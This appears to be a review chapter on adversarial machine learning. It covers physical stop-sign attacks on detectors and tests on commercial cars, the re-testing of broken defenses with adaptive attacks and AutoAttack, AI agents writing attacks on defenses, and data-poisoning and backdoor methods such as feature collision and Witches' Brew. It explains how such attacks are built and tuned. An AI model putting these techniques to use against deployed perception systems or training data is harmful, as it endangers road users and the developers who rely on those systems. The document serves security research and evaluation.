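*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) tested a much wider range of distances on full-size stop signs. Its method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), also optimized an average over views. Many of the views were real photographs of a sign from different positions, because the team suspected that simulated changes alone would miss physical effects. A mask confined the perturbation to a few patches shaped to look like graffiti, and the optimization penalized colors that a printer cannot reproduce.

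"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" (2018) tested attacks on two classifiers trained for the study, one on US road signs and one mainly on German signs. In the lab, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60° to the side. On the road, they drove toward it from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth video frame. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier correctly identified a clean sign from the same position. With black and white stickers on a stop sign, the US classifier labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in 100% of lab photos and 84.8% of road frames. The German classifier labeled it a speed limit 80 sign in 80% of lab photos and 87.5% of road frames.

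The researchers had cropped every picture by hand before classifying it, so that the sign sat in the frame as it had when they computed the stickers. With these crops, the perturbation appeared to work under most viewing conditions. When they switched to roughly random crops that contained most of the sign, the classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label 70% and 60% of the time on average. They still failed to label the sign "stop" in 90% and 100% of cases, so the crop affected which wrong label they gave more than whether the label was wrong.

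The Illinois group's reply focused on the cropping. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the published photos and videos through YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then labels each one. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photos, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. The group reported no detection percentages because they thought the effect was too strong to need statistics.

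Critics of the sticker attack argued that cropping closely to the sign and resizing the result to 32 × 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A real detector places its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern would appear shifted and rescaled within the box. It also uses more pixels and may use the sign's surroundings. This is a convincing criticism of what the stickers implied for roads, since no car receives hand-cropped images.

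The reply's evidence about detectors had the same weakness as the group's first paper. Eykholt and colleagues had tuned the stickers to two small classifiers, and nobody had yet tuned them to YOLO or Faster R-CNN. Lu and colleagues claimed only that no one had shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

### Signs built to fool detectors

In December 2017, Eykholt's group reported in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* that it could make YOLO miss or mislabel a stop sign. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues pointed out in *ShapeShifter* (2018) that the note did not reveal the algorithm and that its video showed only a short-range indoor test.

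The same month, three of the four Illinois researchers reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had done it too (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They computed a single pattern over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs. All three versions they made reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when inserted digitally into videos. As printed signs, two of them worked only occasionally. The third, which had a much more extreme pattern, escaped detection in a drive-by video, though the researchers cautioned that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped.

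Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues published their method in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), where they reported that their early perturbations failed when the sign moved from its original position in the picture. YOLO v2 divides the picture into a 19 × 19 grid and predicts five boxes from each cell. When the sign moves, it falls in different cells, where different network weights apply. To hide the sign, an attacker must keep the stop-sign probability below the detection threshold in all 1,805 boxes.

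The team therefore minimized the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in the image, randomly varying the sign's position and rotation in every round. They tested a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of stickers, and filmed each one from a starting distance of 30 feet until the sign left the frame. They optimized both attacks against YOLO v2, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

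| | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

The attack's success rate was 13 to 22 percentage points lower outdoors than indoors on the detector it was built for, and 40 to 46 points lower on the other one. In an indoor test of the poster alone, the attack would have appeared to transfer perfectly.

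Chen and colleagues applied expectation over transformation directly to Faster R-CNN. They set up an altered stop sign beside a real one in a parking lot and drove toward the pair from about 200 feet. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. It recognized an altered sign as a stop sign in one of 1,217 frames across three altered designs.

The designs had to be conspicuous to work well, however. A fainter version of the one meant to pass as a person succeeded in 13% of indoor photos, compared with 87% for the strong version. The designs also tended to work on only one detector. Six other detectors still recognized one of them as a stop sign in all 15 indoor photos. By mid-2018, an attacker could make a sign that worked from most positions, at least with full access to the detector and no need to be subtle.

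### What the car does with a missed sign

These studies counted the frames in which the detector missed the sign, but a car does not decide whether to brake separately for each frame. The Illinois group had assumed in July 2017 that a car would take a majority vote across frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected something similar, so they thought it mattered that YOLO missed the sign in most frames. Stickers that hide a sign in 63.5% of frames succeed under a majority rule but fail if one clear detection is enough to make the car brake.

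*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested published attacks against a complete driving system in simulation. The researchers put printed signs by a real road and filmed them at distances from 45 meters down to 4 meters. They measured how often each of four detectors found the sign in nine distance ranges, then fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software. The tracker estimates where an object should be and keeps track of it through frames where the detector misses it.

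The team ran five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, ten times at each speed. The attacks had success rates between 5.2% and 71.2% when judged on the detector alone, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line. The attacks worked mainly at long range, where the car did not yet need to detect the sign. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 meters to stop, and under one of the attacks the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 meters. The tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake.

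The 71.2% was also inflated for a simpler reason. It averages the rates at which YOLO v2 missed the altered sign over nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest ranges YOLO v2 also missed the unaltered sign every time. By the same calculation, an unaltered stop sign has an "attack success rate" of 66%. Eykholt and colleagues' 2017 test counted only positions from which the model classifies the unaltered sign correctly, a rule that would have excluded most of this inflation.

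Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking and tracking, and matched the sign sizes used in the optimization to those a camera records on a real approach. In simulation, these changes raised the rate of stop-line violations by around 70 percentage points. The old attacks had failed because their designers had ignored the rest of the car.

### Tests on commercial cars

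*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving, but a result from one car is weak evidence about others. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four recent car models from leading US brands. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to name the exact models.

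The researchers chose the three published attacks that had hidden signs from detectors other than the ones they were built on. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them and checked them against the original setups. Two came within about three percentage points of the published rates, and one did better than the original. The researchers generated each attack using two public detectors, printed the signs, and drove past them on the roof of a parking structure. Not every car recognizes both stop signs and speed limit signs, so they tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, three times each.

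In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign every time. In the other two, the attack hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested the attacks on unfamiliar academic models. The published rates did not predict which attack would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations. RP2, whose stickers had hidden a sign from Faster R-CNN outdoors in only 18.9% of frames, was one of the two that succeeded.

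This re-test also used fixed conditions, with all driving done on sunny afternoons at 5 miles per hour, which gives a car seven times as long to detect a sign as it would have at 35. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate counts all sales by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

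### Remembering a sign

Part of the explanation may be that some cars store a sign after it is out of view, a feature that earlier studies had not considered. Wang and colleagues parked each of four cars, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still had the sign stored after 60 seconds and cleared it or acted on it only when they passed its location. Ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for no more than about three seconds.

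This memory has opposite effects on two kinds of attack. To hide a sign, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To make the car register a sign that does not exist, one success is enough. If there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, then

hiding succeeds with probability xᵐ

a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 50% and m = 5, the results are 3% and 97%. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both.

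Applying the formulas to measurements on academic detectors changed the ranking of attacks. One published method had a hiding version and a false-sign version. With full access to the detector, the hiding version succeeded in about three times as many frames as the false-sign version. With memory included, its estimated success was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the false-sign version. The commercial tests covered only hiding attacks, which memory makes harder, so they don't show that commercial systems resist false-sign attacks.

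Both formulas treat the moments as independent, which is doubtful because a printed pattern tends to either work consistently against a given detector or fail consistently. In the car tests, every combination either failed all three times or succeeded all three times. If successes cluster like this, hiding is easier than xᵐ implies.

Memory also cannot explain the whole gap. The one car without it resisted all six hiding attacks the team tried on it, and the car that two attacks defeated had it. The commercial detectors may differ too much from the public detectors used to compute the attacks, as the weak transfer in the 2018 experiments suggests. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor and say they cannot determine the causes without access to the manufacturers' software.

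### Defenses for detectors

Developers of defenses for driving systems have also tested against attackers who do not adapt. Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, proposed a check that runs the detector on each video frame twice, once on the original and once with fewer color levels, and compares the results, which should differ more for an adversarial frame. The check gives more weight to large objects and raises an alarm only if the disagreement lasts longer than the tracker keeps missing objects in memory. They reported 17.76% higher accuracy than with a standard comparison measure. They tested the check on driving videos with digitally altered frames inserted, using a strong gradient attack on YOLO, random noise and brightness changes. None of these attacks was designed to keep the detector's output stable when the number of color levels fell, and none had to work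 on a printed object.

An attack designed to work from changing views is a harder test for defenses that alter the image. Earlier work had found that cropping, rescaling, JPEG compression and reducing the number of colors removed many adversarial patterns. Lu and colleagues found that simple defenses failed against their stop-sign patterns, which had to survive changes in size and angle as the camera approached. The ImageNet defense that randomly resized each picture later failed against the same kind of attack.

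## Evaluation rules and standard attack suites, 2019–2026

By the end of 2018, outside researchers had broken so many image-classifier defenses that a new robustness figure meant little until someone other than the developers had checked it. Researchers tried to fix this with written guidance on how to test a defense and a standard set of attacks that anyone could run without tuning.

### The 2019 guidance

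Carlini and colleagues published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* in February 2019. The nine contributors included people who had broken defenses and people who had built them, such as Nicolas Papernot, who had proposed defensive distillation, and Aleksander Mądry. The group advised developers who had finished a defense to try as hard as possible to show that it does not work. They also warned that attacks very often fail only because the tester has made a correctable mistake.

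Most of the document is a checklist. Its contributors say each item would have revealed the flaw in several published evaluations. The table lists the main items.

| Check | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defense, including any cleaning step or detector | A test that used only images made to fool the undefended model |
| Double the number of rounds, which should not raise the attack's success | An attack that stopped too early |
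| Allow very large changes, which should reduce accuracy to guessing | Masked gradients |
| Run attacks that use no gradients, which should do worse than those that do | Masked gradients |
| Transfer images from a very similar model | Masked gradients |
| Fix a randomized defense's random choices and confirm that the attack then works | An attack that random noise has merely confused |
| Use attacks that played no part in training | A network fitted to one attack |
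| Try any new attack on a defense already known to be broken | A fault in the attack itself |
| Report accuracy on unaltered pictures and, for detectors, false alarms | A defense that gains robustness by failing or rejecting ordinary pictures |

The guidance also advises against adding near-copies of one attack to a test. The basic iterative method and PGD, for example, differ only in whether the search starts from a random point. It also recommends that developers release their code and trained models, because Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as attacking them.

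Carlini and colleagues begin their checklist by warning readers not to follow it mindlessly. They call the items neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defense could probably pass them all, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known, did not meet every one.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of new defenses whose developers tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also obtained the source code for every defense they wanted to examine, then tested whether the better evaluations had produced more reliable results.

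### Thirteen defenses re-tested by hand

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), each to illustrate a different idea. They defeated all thirteen under the threat models the developers had stated. Almost all of the original papers included an adaptive attack, but many developers had reused one that others had adapted to an earlier defense. The team needed no new techniques, and their final attacks were consistently simpler than the developers' own. Twelve of the development teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

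One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), keeps the k largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values are largest, which makes the output jump. The developers designed it this way to make gradients useless. They reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and 13.1% without it.

The developers had run gradient-based attacks for 20 to 40 rounds, without repeating them from new starting points. They knew that the defense disrupted gradients, so they also transferred adversarial images from a separately trained copy of the network, which they called the strongest black-box attack. But transfer is often weak, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they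 can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy. The developers had not tried any attack that queries the defended network directly and learns from its outputs.

The re-test went in three steps:

1. The team ran PGD for 400 rounds. The loss swung up and down instead of rising, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by chance.
2. They plotted the loss close to a clean picture. It stayed flat over very short distances and then jumped to a new level. A gradient describes only the flat stretch where the attacker computes it, so it gives no information about the jumps.
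3. They estimated the average slope over a wider area from 20,000 random perturbations of the picture, and followed that average for 100 rounds.

The accuracy of k-WTA models fell to 0.16% with adversarial training and to 0% without it. Adversarial training alone does far better than 0.16%, so adding k-WTA had removed nearly all of the training's benefit.

The second case, a detector from a paper called *The Odds are Odd*, had a more convincing original test. The detector relies on the idea that noise disturbs adversarial pictures more than ordinary ones. Call the gap between the logit of the predicted class and that of a rival class the "lead". The detector adds random noise to the picture many times and computes

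score = lead without noise − average lead with noise

The defense rejects an image if any rival class scores above a threshold. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

They had tried to adapt the attack to the defense's randomness by combining PGD with expectation over transformation, so that noise would not easily undo the adversarial images. This attack did better than plain PGD but still rarely succeeded. A hypothetical example with a threshold of 2 shows why.

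| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Attack that makes the smallest possible change | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| PGD | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 30 | 10 |

An attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves the image just across the decision boundary, where noise easily pushes it back. PGD instead raises the network's confidence in the wrong answer far beyond what an ordinary photo would produce. The developers adapted the attack to the randomness by averaging over noise, which makes the wrong answer more stable. But they kept an objective that leaves the confidence abnormally high, so the attack was bound to trigger the detector.

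Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They altered the attacked picture until its logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks, or 10% in a version that needed more computation because it used ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged the new objective over noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, which is lower than the rate at which the detector rejects ordinary pictures.

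The table shows three more of the thirteen. The first two came with no adaptive test at all.

| Defense | Original result | Weakness of the original test | Result of the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing the image before classification | Over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels | Used images made to fool the undefended model | A median of 14.8 changed pixels, about the same as with no defense |
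| A new loss function for training | 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Attacked with a loss that did not suit the defense | Under 0.5% accuracy |
| A generative classifier with a detector | Some accuracy left even after very large changes | Existing attacks struggled with a score made of four terms, only one of which mattered | 100% attack success on CIFAR-10 |

The claim for the first of these was implausible from the start, because changing 25 pixels of an MNIST digit can make people read it differently.

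A developer can also run a recommended check and misread it. One team trained a group of classifiers whose answers together form an error-correcting code, and plotted accuracy against the size of the change allowed to each pixel. At a limit of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was still nearly 40%, even though an attacker could then turn every picture into the same flat gray and leave any classifier guessing. The developers cited the plot as crucial evidence that they were not masking gradients, because accuracy fell quickly as the limit grew. Tramèr and colleagues traced the fault to a series of logarithms and related steps in the code that made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed these steps, targeted each wrong label in turn from several starting points, and reduced accuracy from the reported 57% to under 5%.

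### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, agreed that developers who tried to follow the guidance could still get a misleading result. They blamed the lack of any reliable procedure that works without tuning for each new defense, and proposed one called AutoAttack. It consists of four attacks, which run with the same settings on every model:

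- Auto-PGD with the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1.
- Auto-PGD with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error and also tries nine labels.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, using up to 5,000 queries.

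A picture counts as broken if any of the four succeeds, which follows the 2019 advice to take the worst result for each input.

Auto-PGD removes the fixed step size, the main setting that testers used to get wrong. It starts with steps twice as large as the perturbation limit. At scheduled checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss or if the search has stalled. The only setting left is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

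The new loss deals with the problem that had protected defensive distillation, where very large logits made the gradient vanish. It is called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form, where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits, it is

DLR = − ( z_y − highest other logit ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, the DLR is −2/4, or −0.5. If a network multiplies all its logits by 100, they become 500, 300 and 100. The DLR is still −0.5, but the cross-entropy gradient would round to zero. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% with the DLR loss.

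Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on models from 35 recent papers. For 48 of the 49 models without random components, it found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that of the original test, which used a version of PGD with 180 restarts. AutoAttack also gave lower figures than reported in all nine tests of randomized defenses, by more than 10 points in seven.

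For those nine tests, Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 computations, left out FAB because random variation tends to undo its very small changes, and shortened Square Attack. They had to make a different version of AutoAttack for a whole class of defenses, though it needed no tuning for individual ones.

### Standard suites and hand-built attacks

Both teams attacked k-WTA with nearly identical limits on the change to each pixel. The version Croce and Hein used had a reported accuracy of 52.4%.

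| Attack on k-WTA with adversarial training | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD with the new loss | 32.34% |
| FAB | 79.28%, the same as with no attack |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 18.50% |
| Attack built by Tramèr and colleagues | 0.16% |

AutoAttack was strong enough to refute the developers' claim, but 18.5% was also a badly wrong estimate of the defense's true robustness.

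Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen cases that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated every defense. If so, a standard suite is also a fixed attack. AutoAttack computes a new perturbation for each picture from the model's gradients and scores, but it follows the same procedure for every defense. For example, it has no step for evading a detector, so it could not have replaced the logit-matching attack on *The Odds are Odd*. Developers also know the suite's four attacks in advance and could keep adjusting a defense until it passes.

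The result of a hand-built attack depends on the attacker's skill and patience. If one expert spends a week on a defense and another spends an afternoon on its rival, the two robustness figures are a poor basis for judging which defense is better. AutoAttack applies the same attacks with the same effort to both. Croce and Hein presented it as the minimum that any new defense should face, not as the ultimate attack. On that reading, the two teams mostly agree, and it would be a mistake to treat passing AutoAttack as proof of robustness.

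RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, combines the two approaches. Its maintainers, Croce and colleagues, run AutoAttack on every model and exclude some defenses that would only make gradient-based attacks fail. To stop developers from fitting defenses to AutoAttack, they also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack warns that its accuracy estimate may be too high. The leaderboard ranks each model by its lowest accuracy under any known attack.

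This rule decides first place in the main CIFAR-10 ranking, where each pixel may change by up to 8/255. As of April 2026, RobustBench listed an adversarially trained network from 2024 first, with 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to that same network, was second. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 1.6 points, but an attack that applies BPDA to the added operation reduces its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. The whole apparent gain therefore came from the fixed test. *VanillaBench*, a 2026 comparison that uses only the AutoAttack scores, still names MeanSparse as the most robust model.

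The error in AutoAttack's figures seems to depend on the kind of defense. For adversarially trained networks, whose gradients are informative, nobody has found an attack that lowers the leader's 73.71%, and a computationally heavy PGD attack with 180 restarts improved on AutoAttack by only 0.03 points on another network. For k-WTA, which deliberately disrupts gradients, AutoAttack was off by about 18 points. The suite is therefore more trustworthy for comparing variations on a known method than for evaluating a new kind of defense.

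### Attacks written by AI agents

Nasr and colleagues wrote that the best way to attack most image defenses had been for a person to write and run code for the particular defense. AI agents can now write code, so they might be able to automate the step that Tramèr and colleagues thought required a person.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure this. They searched more than 600,000 papers, found 211 distinct defenses with public code, and tried to run them. Most did not work after a few hours of effort, often because they depended on outdated software. The 46 papers that remained provided 51 implementations. For comparison, the team added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course that rewrites real defenses to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible.

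An agent receives the defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions whose changes stay within the usual size limits. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on them falls below half its normal level. This is easier than defeating the defense completely, but a program can check it without human judgment.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. The team then designed an agent that works through four steps, and recorded how many of the 51 real defenses it got through at each one. These are the results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025:

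| Step | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense correctly on a picture | 31 |
| Make it produce gradients | 22 |
| Run a one-step attack that works | 13 |
| Run a many-step attack that works | 11 |

The largest group of failures came before any attack began, when the agent could not get 20 defenses running in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Later failures came from masked gradients. The agent never found a fix when the gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, a problem that BPDA and the hand-built attacks had addressed. The agent did not do significantly better when its instructions included a published paper describing a successful attack on the defense.

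Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) updated the scores in the version they presented at ICML that July. The table combines both sets of results.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The exercises and the real defenses use similar ideas and differ mainly in how tidy the code is. Testing on the exercises made the agents look two to six times as capable as they were on real defenses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also beat its successor on the exercises but lost to it on real defenses. A benchmark of attackers can therefore mislead just as a benchmark of defenses can.

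A 37% success rate suggests that adapting attacks can be automated to some extent, though a standard attack may have been enough to break some of these defenses once the agent had the code running. The rate is still far too low for an agent's failure to count as evidence that a defense is safe. These figures date from mid-2025 and probably understate what agents can do now, because much stronger models have appeared since. The early runs cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so cost is unlikely to be an obstacle.

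Later work of this kind is mostly on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, coded and tested new white-box attack algorithms, and the resulting algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants read the code of three prompt-injection defenses and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

### Adversarial training still leads

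The re-tests overturned many individual claims and changed the ranking of the published results. In Croce and Hein's main CIFAR-10 comparison, the two highest robust accuracies that developers had reported were 68.7% and 66.9%. Under AutoAttack, these fell to 36.45% and 26.93%. The adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released years earlier fell only three points, to 44.04%, so it was more robust than both newer models. The best model after the re-test, at 59.53%, combined adversarial training with extra data.

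The current leader, at 73.71%, also uses adversarial training, with 300 million additional synthetic images. The method has therefore stayed on top through every change in how researchers test, and its best score has risen by about 30 points since Mądry's network. An attacker can still make the best model misclassify more than a quarter of CIFAR-10's small images with changes that are hard to see. The ranking may also be becoming a poorer guide to current research, since Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024.

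Bunzel also measured a loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures that the usual reports obscure. Developers normally report accuracy on these pictures, as the 2019 guidance asks, but rarely include an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. Across 96 CIFAR-10 models, the adversarially trained version was on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. For about half of the models across all the rankings, Bunzel used a related design because nobody had published results for an ordinary network of the exact design. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14 points, while the other two hardly change.

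## Attacks and safeguards that depended on one training setup, 2018–2025

The attacks covered so far all start from a finished model. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers earlier, with some of the data the model learns from. Developers collect many training sets from websites where anyone can post, and nobody can check millions of pictures by hand. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 28 organizations that feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning.

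Some poisoning attacks train a backdoor, or hidden response, into a model. The model behaves normally unless a picture contains the attacker's trigger, such as a small patch, in which case it gives the label the attacker wants. Triggerless poisoning makes the model mislabel one particular picture, which the attacker does not alter.

An attacker who poisons training data has to prepare it before the victim trains on it, and usually has no control over how the victim trains. In a research paper, though, the same people poison the data and train the model. Several early attacks worked well under the training setup in the paper that introduced them but badly under others. Later, some safeguards for language models that had survived one training run failed when the data was reshuffled.

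### Feature collision

Ali Shafahi and colleagues introduced an attack called feature collision in 2018. Most layers of an image classifier turn a picture x into a list of numbers, its features f(x), and the last layer chooses a label from those numbers. Suppose an attacker wants a model to label one particular airplane photo, t, as a frog. The attacker takes an ordinary frog picture, b, and looks for an altered version x that minimizes

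‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the picture's features toward those of the airplane. The second keeps the picture looking like the original frog, and β sets the balance between them. Someone checking the training set should see a frog labeled "frog", but the last layer receives almost the same numbers as it would for the airplane. When the victim fine-tunes the model (continues its training) on data that includes this picture, the last layer learns to output "frog" for those numbers, and so for the airplane photo too.

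The attacker uses one network to compute a poison image whose features nearly match those of a target photo of an airplane. The match carries over only if the victim's network produces similar features. A different architecture or further training of the early layers can separate the two images again. The attack also depends on the exact photo, because a second photo of the same airplane has different features.

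The convex polytope attack, published in 2019, surrounds the target with several poisons instead of placing each one on top of it. The target's features become a weighted average of theirs:

f(t) = Σ cⱼ · f(xⱼ), where every cⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ cⱼ = 1

If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features and the last layer is linear, the target's scores are the same weighted average of the poisons' scores. So if "frog" has the highest score on every poison, it also has the highest score on the target. This gives the attacker more room for error, but the argument still depends on the victim's features matching the attacker's.

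### The poisoning benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the original tests of these two attacks and of two backdoor attacks. The clean-label backdoor distorts correctly labeled pictures and then adds a patch to them. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses feature collision with patched pictures, so the patch never appears in the training data.

The researchers ran 100 trials for each result, randomly choosing the target picture, the base pictures and one of ten pretrained networks each time. The original feature collision paper used 30 trials and the original convex polytope paper used 50, always on the same pretrained networks. The researchers started with a baseline close to each original setup, then changed one feature at a time. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

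| Setup | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Common optimizer and data augmentation | 51% | 19% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (same as baseline) | 80% | 18% |
| Each pixel changed by at most 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Pretraining on a separate dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
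| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (same as baseline) | 2% |
| Target picture flipped left to right | 7% | 40% | – | – |

The optimizer in the second row is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Data augmentation means training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the pictures. Both were standard practice for image classifiers, but the original papers on feature collision and convex polytope used neither. (For convex polytope, the benchmark paper gives 19% in its text and 12% in its appendix.) With augmentation but the original optimizer, Adam, feature collision scored 42%, so the switch to SGD does not explain its fall. Convex polytope scored 37% with Adam, so the optimizer also mattered for that attack.

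The models originally attacked were also rather poor classifiers. The baseline network for feature collision, a small variant of the 2012 AlexNet design, classified 74% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With augmentation and SGD, the same design reached 86%, and ResNet-18, a more modern network, reached 95%. Hidden-trigger attack success fell from 69% to 18% on ResNet-18 even without augmentation or SGD.

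Anyone inspecting the training data would have noticed some of the poisoned images. The feature-collision method blends a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimizing it, and it sets no firm limit on the changes that follow. One of the resulting cat images was unrecognizable. The attack's success rate fell to 7% when changes were limited to 8/255 per pixel, the usual limit in research on adversarial examples.

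Some attacks succeeded more often under more realistic conditions. Convex polytope's success rate rose from 88% to 100% when the victim had pretrained on different data, which is how people normally reuse a network. The original papers had each tested mainly one pair of classes, such as airplane and frog, but this had not inflated their results. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair and 92% on random pairs.

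The size of the dataset could reverse the ranking of attacks. Researchers usually state a poisoner's budget as a percentage of the training data, which hides this effect. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the budget at 1% and varied the size of the dataset. With 5 poisoned pictures among 500, convex polytope succeeded every time and the clean-label backdoor 6% of the time. With 500 among 50,000, convex polytope succeeded 26% of the time and the clean-label backdoor 92%.

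The team then built a standard benchmark with fixed limits and common training practices. When the victim trained a CIFAR-10 network from scratch, with 500 poisons in the training set, none of the four attacks succeeded in more than 3% of trials. A newer attack, Witches' Brew, succeeded in 26%. Training from scratch especially weakens feature collision, because the victim's features do not exist yet when the attacker computes the poison.

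### Poisons made for varied training

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, dropped the idea of matching features. A network learns by following the gradient of its training loss, so they looked for poisons whose gradient points the same way as the gradient that would teach the network the wrong label for the target. In the notation of the frog example, the attacker minimizes

1 − cos( gradient for t with the label "frog", summed gradient for the poisons with their own labels )

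where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The attacker can compute this on a single pretrained network. The victim starts from different random parameters, so the match has to survive on networks the attacker has never seen. To help with this, the team randomly shifted, cropped and flipped the poisons at every step of the search, much as expectation over transformation had done for changing camera views.

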